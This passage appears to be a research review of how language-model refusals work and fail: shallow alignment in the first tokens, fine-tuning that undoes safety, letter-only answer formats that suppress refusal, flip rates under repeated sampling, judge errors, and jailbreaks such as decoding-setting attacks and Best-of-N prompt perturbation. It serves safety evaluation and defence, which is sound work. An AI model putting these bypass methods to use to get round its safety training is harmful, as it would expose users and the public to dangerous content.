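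Training could therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening words. The experiment shows that this is possible, and the KL curves and a test that undid the training are evidence that real training does it. In that test, Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities had changed most at the first few tokens.

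These findings all concern small models from 2023 and 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, says such findings fit the shallow account in selected models and settings, but do not establish that later training changes only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### Why training may leave later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training might mainly affect the first few tokens. First, people who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, and hardly anyone writes an example that begins a harmful answer and refuses halfway through. Second, in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

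Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. An autoregressive model is one that predicts each token from those before it, and autoregressive consistency is its tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the base model becomes almost certain of the next token once an answer is under way. For any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The assumption covers both refusals and harmful answers.
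2. Training on an example refusal adjusts the model in proportion to a gradient, which depends on how badly the model predicted each token. For the standard loss, −log P(token), the gradient with respect to that token's own score is 1 − P in size. A token with probability 0.05 gives 0.95, and one with probability 0.99 gives only 0.01.
3. The opening of the refusal therefore provides most of the learning signal. After t_c, the gradient of the model's predictions with respect to its parameters is below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the token scores.
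4. The first update leaves the later predictions almost unchanged, so their gradients are still small at the second update, and so on.

The theorem covers supervised training on example answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It does not cover reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. It also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which limits how much training can change the model in total.

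The first step is the weakest. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5, far from certainty, and the researchers claim support only for a weaker version of the assumption. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer implies any reduction. The many later tokens would still have sizeable gradients (one of Qi and colleagues' example refusals is 325 tokens long). The intuition may still hold, because much of the remaining uncertainty is about how to word the refusal and little is about whether to refuse, but the theorem does not distinguish between the two.

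*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the concentration. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. This would apply to any training text, predictable or not.

If consistency is the underlying cause, a refusal should also be able to switch to compliance partway through. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the aligned Llama-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B continue. The outcome was harmful more than 75% of the time. The opening of an answer seems to matter because that is where its direction is normally set, and a later change can matter just as much. A model sampling freely would rarely write such a passage in the middle of a refusal, so the result doesn't show how often this happens without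 interference.

### Why 95% "I" does not mean 5% harm

The split between refusing and complying shows in the first-token probabilities. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged these probabilities over many requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95, since this model's refusals typically begin "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On harmless requests, the probability was much more spread out, and the most likely token, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

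As in Forking Paths Analysis, the harm probability p is an average over what follows each possible first token, weighted by that token's probability. It therefore differs from the 5% chance that the answer to a harmful request starts with a token other than "I". Suppose that answers starting with "I" are harmful once in 1,000 times. If 10% of the answers with other openings are harmful, p is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. If all of them are harmful, p is about 5.1%. Openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" usually lead to refusals too, so p should be well below 5%, but measuring it requires sampling complete answers.

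Qi and colleagues found that the aligned Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. So about 13 of its 330 answers began some other way, yet its measured rate of harmful answers was 0%.

Like an average harm probability, the 0.95 can hide differences between requests. "I" could be nearly certain on 95 requests out of 100 and nearly impossible on the other five.

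### When the answer has to be a letter

If refusals depend on their opening words, an instruction that rules out those words should make refusals rarer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were given the questions twice, once as open questions and once with four options and an instruction to answer with a single letter.

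Llama refused the open questions about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They chose the correct letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the others, so they had the knowledge needed to answer the questions they refused.

The researchers then looked for the part of the prompt that changed the model's response. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused as open questions but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt contained the options but no instruction about the format, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 as the first token. Adding an instruction to give only a letter reduced the probability of "I" to about 0.05 and raised that of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left "I" at 0.34 to 0.52. Different wordings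 of the instruction had the same effect, and Qwen behaved similarly.

The two kinds of opening seem to compete inside the network. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions) that contributed most to the letters, the probability of "I" in Llama rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Refusal recovered only partially in Llama, and in Qwen it did not return at all.

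The researchers treat an opening "I" as a sign of refusal, or either "I" or "As" for Qwen. In Llama's open answers, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of non-refusals. But the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which favours refusals that begin with "I" and could miss others. About 13% of the answers that began with "I" were not refusals, because non-refusals greatly outnumbered refusals.

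A single letter contains far less information than a set of instructions, so the loss of refusal here is less serious than a harmful answer. It matters more for evaluation, because a model's score on such a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether it would refuse the same question in conversation.

### Where reasoning models decide

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that whether a reasoning model will refuse is often predictable at the start of its chain of thought, before it has written out any reasoning about the request. They studied four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted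 little, so someone reading only the text would miss the signal. The signal was weak while the model read most of the request, and rose sharply just before it began writing.

The researchers also cut each chain of thought off after its first 20% and sampled eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so the score is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a 95% chance of refusal would give 0.19. Most apparent reversals in the chains also had little effect, since about 74% of them came when at least 95% of sampled answers already had the same verdict.

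This places much of the decision in the first fifth of the chain of thought, but the request alone may not determine the outcome, because resampling from the start could still flip it. The disagreement score is computed with that first fifth fixed, so it would stay near zero even if one beginning always led to refusal and another always led to compliance.

The text of the chain of thought also has some influence of its own on whether a model refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to push it towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain in place and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain under the altered activations, 94% of refusals reversed. The new chain alone preserved 48% of that effect after they stopped altering the activations.

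*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a much later turning point in some reasoning models. A probe for refusal gave high scores through most of the chain of thought, but the scores dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer, and the models then complied.

These findings are easier to reconcile if recognising a harmful request is separate from committing to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined the internal signals of a medical language model. While the model was still reading, signs of a safety concern appeared in 11 of 14 requests that it refused and in none of 20 harmless ones, but also in all six harmful requests that it went on to fulfil. Signs of an explicit refusal were mostly absent until the model began its answer. The samples are small, but they suggest that a probe used to locate the decision to refuse may instead be detecting that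 the model has recognised harm, which can happen well before the model commits to an answer and does not guarantee a refusal.

### Training that changes later tokens

With some training methods, a short span of tokens still determines the answer, but it comes after an assessment of the request. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision such as "refuse", and then the reply. The KL divergence between each model before and after this training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision word and faded during the reply. The researchers could make the reply more or less safe by overwriting the decision word.

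Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made it differ more from the base model at later token positions. The result counts against the claim in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that dependence on the first few tokens is inherent in autoregressive training regardless of the method, since the choice of examples appears to make a large difference.

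*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded safe reasoning as well as safe answers. On a benchmark that scores both, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety scores rose from 25% to 78% for reasoning and from 72% to 99% for answers. These scores do not show which tokens the training affected.

### Models that do not write from left to right

In the models described so far, the first token in the text is also the first one chosen, but in a diffusion language model, the first token chosen can be anywhere in the answer. The model starts with a row of masked positions. At each step, it predicts a token for every position that is still masked and keeps some of these predictions, which then stay fixed.

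Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When these models refused, the words "sorry" and "can't" mostly appeared within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. To separate the effects of time and position, the researchers fixed a short phrase of refusal or compliance somewhere in the answer before the first step, then let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

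| Model | No fixed phrase | Refusal at the start | Refusal 75% of the way through | Compliance at the start | Compliance 75% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 86.3% | 7.7% | 41.9% | 94.6% | 88.8% |
| LLaDA, aligned | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream, base | 66.5% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 93.3% | 70.3% |
| Dream, aligned | 1.9% | 0% | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

A phrase fixed early in generation can affect the verdict even when it is near the end of the answer. This effect is large in LLaDA and small in Dream. In both models, the same phrase has a much greater effect at the beginning of the answer, so position still matters when a model can write in any order.

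In another test, Wang and colleagues made the models commit to a refusal word at a chosen step if that word was already the leading candidate somewhere in the answer. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps reduced harmful answers, but the benefit faded after step 8.

The models also came close to refusing in many unsafe answers. In 98% of the aligned LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the leading candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the model committed to a refusal word in only 4.1% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7 consecutive steps in the unsafe answers, compared with 21 in the safe ones.

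## How often refusals flip when the same request is repeated

The most direct test of a refusal is to resend the same request verbatim and compare the answers. Researchers have repeated requests from a few times to 10,000 times. Most requests get the same verdict every time when repeated only a few times, but over thousands of repeats, some models give at least one apparently harmful answer to most harmful requests. Judges' mistakes may account for part of that rise.

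### Twenty answers to each request

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 answers as refuse, partial or comply. The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

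| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The flip rates in the last column are higher partly because they are based on 20 answers instead of five. A label with a 2% chance of appearing in any one answer appears in about 10% of batches of five and 33% of batches of 20. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of samples.

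Larsen also computed a stability index for each request:

stability index = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20

The index is 1 when all 20 answers get the same label, and it can't fall below 0.35, because one of the three labels must appear at least seven times. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable, less than half the share that flipped. So for most requests that flipped, at least 16 of the 20 answers still got the same label.

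The index measures consistency, not safety. A model that complied with a request all 20 times would score a perfect 1. A model that refused 15 times would score 0.75 whether its other five answers were all partial or all fully compliant.

Many of these flips are changes to or from "partial". The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged "partial" with "comply", and to 11.4% when Larsen merged it with "refuse". The 11.4% is the share of requests that got full compliance in some answers but not in others, which is closest to what most people would call a flipped refusal.

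More flips also didn't mean more compliance. The share of compliant answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may have been less coherent and so failed to address the request.

### Copyright requests and other unclear cases

Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and put 112 of them, about 13% of the set, in this category. Their average stability index was 0.568, and 89.3% were unstable. Of the 118 hacking requests, 22% were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

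Larsen attributes the difference to the models' training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. This seems plausible, and it means the overall flip rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. A benchmark with no copyright requests would probably show a noticeably lower rate.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts someone would need to get a compliant answer. At least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Among these, the median expected number of attempts was 2. The model therefore complied at least half of the time in about half of these cases, so many of them were not refusals that occasionally failed. The estimate also leaves out nearly all rare failures, because a request with a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful answer has only a 2% chance of producing one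 in 20 attempts.

Larsen's advice on sample sizes has the same limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per request. That may be enough to identify the model's most common behaviour, but if the model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, three samples would include a harmful answer only about 3% of the time.

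### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Answers can change between runs even at temperature 0, where the sampler makes no random draws and a new seed should have no effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to only 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded requests, between 12% and 58% of greedy answers were identical from one run to the next, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

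The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

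Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points to batching, citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic.
2. The software on the graphics processor chooses how to split up its sums according to the batch size.
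3. A different split leads to different rounding, so the scores of the possible next tokens change very slightly.
4. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one ahead, and greedy decoding takes it.
5. The model continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and each subnetwork has limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) explains that, as a result, which subnetworks process one user's tokens can depend on what other users are sending at the same time.

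*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how batching affects refusals at temperature 0. Across three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the safety label assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the scorer misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

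Flip rates across 15 models ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Responses changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, so batching did not generally make these models less safe.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had changed. With the standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes, at least in these three small models.

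Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0 are much higher than 0.16%, partly because Larsen compared five answers per request and used three labels. Some of the flips also came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge labelled them inconsistently in 9 cases (5.8%). If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself, compared with the 81 that Larsen counted. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled identical answers inconsistently for only 1 of 643 requests, so most of that model's flips at temperature 0 are probably real.

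Repeating a request under greedy decoding is a poor substitute for sampling, because rounding differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. If "I" has a probability of 60% and "Sure" has 40%, greedy decoding will choose "I" every time, however the server batches the requests. Identical greedy refusals are therefore weak evidence that the probability of sampling a harmful answer is low.

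### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, again without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
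|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the model could still refuse almost every time.

For 82% of requests, none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers was harmful, but these requests could still produce a harmful answer. If the probability of harm were 3 in 10,000, all 10,000 answers would be harmless about 5% of the time. The test can therefore rule out probabilities much above that, but not smaller ones.

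The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 5 of the 313 requests. With few samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples it had done so for more. This can happen when one model has a fairly high probability of answering a few requests harmfully and the other has a very low probability of doing so for many requests.

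*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) likewise found that models with similar scores on a test with three greedy answers per prompt could have very different failure rates under repeated sampling. However, Broadwater counted any unsafe or incoherent answer as a failure, so the failure rates include gibberish as well as harmful content.

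Angell and colleagues compare a single greedy answer with multiple samples, so both the temperature and the number of answers differ. A single answer at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner baseline. The results also depend on the threshold for harm. One of the paper's examples, an answer about forged identity documents, scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. It contained a warning that forgery is illegal, followed by steps described as general.

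The experiment required more than 15 million answers, so Angell and colleagues later developed a way to estimate small harm probabilities with less computation.

### Ten answers at higher temperatures

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether requests that a model refused under greedy decoding were still refused under sampling. They took 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks and sampled ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures. The table shows the percentage of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

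| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Temperature 2 is an extreme setting, and the models produced readable text only because truncation removed the least likely tokens. With its default truncation, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 99.97% of test answers at temperature 2, so Howard and colleagues used a different truncation method for that model. The figures for temperature 1 are closer to ordinary use.

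Some flips from refusing to answering were improvements. About half of the prompts were ones that a model should answer, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some of the greedy refusals were mistakes. Howard and colleagues wanted to keep all greedy refusals, even the mistaken ones, because they aimed to stop the temperature from changing a model's decision.

For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers sampled at temperature 2 were harmful.

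The flips seem to be concentrated in a minority of prompts. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B failed to give a coherent refusal in about 5.5% of its answers to prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had the same 5.5% risk, about 43% would have failed at least once in ten answers. The actual figure was 17.2%. Some of the gap arises because the 5.5% includes garbled answers and the 17.2% does not, but much of it is probably because only a minority of prompts are close to the borderline.

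### How much a judge's mistakes could explain

If a judge wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of N harmless answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. Truly harmful answers follow the same formula, with their own probability in place of f. With f = 1 in 10,000, a request that only gets harmless answers would be marked as broken about 1% of the time after 100 samples, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Judge errors alone could therefore produce a table much like the one from Angell and colleagues, even if no answer was harmful.

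Ordinary checks on a judge would not detect such a low error rate. To be 95% confident that f is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to check the judge on about 30,000 harmless answers and find no false alarms. Howard and colleagues checked their panel of three judge models against human labels on 50 answers. The panel matched the human majority on 45, which is reasonable for judging single answers, but 50 answers are too few to measure errors this rare.

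The results for Olmo-3-7B put a rough upper limit on the judge's false alarms. The judge flagged at least one answer for 17.9% of that model's requests. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate f would be only about 2 in 100,000, assuming errors were equally likely on every request. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests, far less than the 74.0% observed.

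That argument assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models, which may be wrong. A model that refuses at length or repeats parts of the request might trigger more false alarms. An error rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 on Llama's answers would produce the entire 74.0%. Many of the failures are probably real, but people would have to read the flagged answers to determine how many.

Missed harmful answers matter less when a request is sampled many times. If a judge has a 50% chance of missing each harmful answer, independently of the others, and a request produces ten of them, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. False alarms matter more as samples are added, so on balance judge errors tend to push worst-case figures up.

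### One set of requests under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published results showing how much the choice of judge can matter. They asked Llama 2-7B to answer 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each, with the same wording and a temperature of 0.8. A request counted as a success if at least one of its answers passed the judge's test.

| Way of judging | Requests with at least one success |
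|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Some answers that were counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One person did the manual review subjectively and without fixed criteria, so the 42% is a rough estimate, though it is close to the 50% from the strictest automatic judge. When the model answered each request only once, all three automatic methods gave a success rate of 0%, so repeated sampling appears to have had a large effect even after allowing for judging errors.

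Disagreement between Larsen's two judges also affects the measured flip rate. Claude and Llama 3.1 70B both labelled the answers of two of the models, and their labels matched 89.1% of the time. But of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as compliant, Llama labelled 940, nearly a third, as refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the removed answers were probably real borderline cases, so the drop doesn't measure judge error alone.

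Researchers can correct for false alarms using the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this for several attacks. In one comparison, the correction moved the best-of-N attack, which repeats a request with random variations, from the highest success rate to the lowest. When Beyer and colleagues made a similar correction to their own results, some success rates dropped considerably, but repeated sampling still found more harmful behaviour than greedy decoding. In most of their successful runs, the judge had flagged several answers, so it is less likely that all of the flags were mistakes.

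*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several answers that the judge flags for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of flagged answers are false alarms and the errors are independent, the chance that the model really failed is 50% with one flagged answer and 97% with five. The gain would be smaller if the judge tended to repeat its mistakes on the same request, which seems likely when a model's refusals are similar.

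### Larger models and the token behind a flip

Nearly all of these figures come from small open-weight models. Howard and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Larsen tested models with at most 12 billion. Howard and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever a model offered it, and Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning first. It is unclear how well the figures apply to the most capable current models, which are far larger and usually reason before they answer.

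Limited evidence shows that commercial models can flip too. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in another, and gave mixed results even at temperature 0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website but never through the developer API, so the product around a model can matter more than chance. Because the test used a single prompt on a sensitive subject, it can't provide a flip rate for dangerous requests.

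Few studies of repeated requests trace a flip back to a particular token. Howard and colleagues came closest, testing Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 43% of its answers differed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens. About half of these no longer began with a known refusal phrase, while the rest refused in different words. This fits the evidence that refusals depend on their opening tokens, but it doesn't establish that any one token caused a flip. To show that, researchers would have to swap the token and resample from that point, as in Forking Paths Analysis.

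Flips at temperature 0 would be convenient to study first, because the token where the two answers diverge is easy to find. Two greedy answers to the same request are identical until rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. Larsen collected many such pairs but reports only their labels, not the tokens where they diverged.

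## Attacks that rely on drawing many samples

An attacker can ignore any number of refusals, because one harmful answer is enough. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. An attacker may also be able to raise the chance per attempt, and raising it to 5% would increase the chance over 100 attempts to 99.4%. Researchers have tried to raise the chance per attempt by changing how the model samples its tokens, making random changes to the request, and searching for a more effective prompt.

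### Changing the decoding settings

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues sampled answers from open models under many decoding settings, such as different temperatures and truncation methods, and found that the jailbreak success rate depended on the settings. Safety training usually leaves some probability on tokens that begin a compliant answer, and the settings affect how often the sampler picks them.

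In most of the more recent tests, more random sampling helped attackers, but the size of the effect varied. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of one published attack rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, while another attack succeeded too rarely to show a clear trend. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that success increased with temperature in most of the models tested, much more in some than in others. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested reasoning models trained to make a safety decision before they start reasoning. Attacks on these models still succeeded more often when sampling was more random, and temperature had a larger effect than truncation.

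Raising the temperature helps an attacker only up to a point, because a harmful answer has to be coherent to be useful. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request from Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate peaked near temperature 1 and then dropped sharply as the answers turned into gibberish.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its decoding settings. Users of some commercial models can't change these settings, but they can still send the same request many times.

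### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only ordinary access to a model. A program randomly changes a harmful request in superficial ways that leave it readable, sends it to the model and has a judge grade the answer. It repeats this with new random changes until an answer is harmful or it reaches a limit. Each attempt is made without using the results of earlier ones.

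The researchers made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none.

Many successes needed far fewer than 10,000 attempts, and on the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% came within the first 100. The attack also worked on requests presented as images or speech. It succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 with a published defence called circuit breaking.

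People reviewed every answer the judge flagged, so false alarms probably explain little of the result. However, they counted an answer as harmful if it contained any information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete.

Requests that took many attempts on one model also tended to take many on others. The rank correlation between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order of difficulty.

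### Varied prompts and varied answers

A best-of-N attack has two sources of randomness, because each attempt uses a new version of the prompt and the model samples a new answer. Hughes and colleagues ran three further tests that help separate the two sources.

In one test, they sent each request unchanged 500 times at temperature 1. Sending 500 varied prompts instead succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests for the three models they highlighted. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the varied prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, which implies about 7% for resending the unchanged request.

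Another test kept the varied prompts but set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the answers. The attack still worked, though its success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

The researchers also took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. The table shows how often the answers were harmful again.

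| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The paper's text gives averages of 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature 0, but the columns average 29% and 33%.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not find reliable jailbreaks. Single prompts were indeed unreliable, since most successful ones failed more often than they worked, but the table is also evidence that wording matters. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on some request. If every version of the prompt had the same harm probability, a version that had succeeded once would succeed again only 0.1% of the time. If five versions in 1,000 had a harm probability of 20% and the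 rest had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but a successful version would work again 20% of the time. For requests that took many attempts, repeat rates of 15% to 46% would point to something like the second case. Easy requests also raise the repeat rates, because almost any version of the prompt may work.

The same example shows why plain resampling does worse. With 1,000 different versions, the attack has a 63% chance of at least one success. With ten versions and 100 answers to each, it has only about a 5% chance, because the ten probably include none of the few versions that work.

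Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied this systematically, using N versions of each request and M answers to each version. The success rate is then

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of 1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N

where p is the harm probability of one version. Biroli sampled up to 300 answers to each of 100 versions on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text, but a check with text changes showed the same general pattern.

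Biroli's model of the results borrows from the physics of particles that escape over a barrier:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α depends only on the request, η is a random amount that depends on the version, and T is the temperature. Both α and η are barriers to a harmful answer, but a higher temperature lowers only the η part. When fitted at temperature 1, this formula predicted results at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a formula in which temperature affected both parts.

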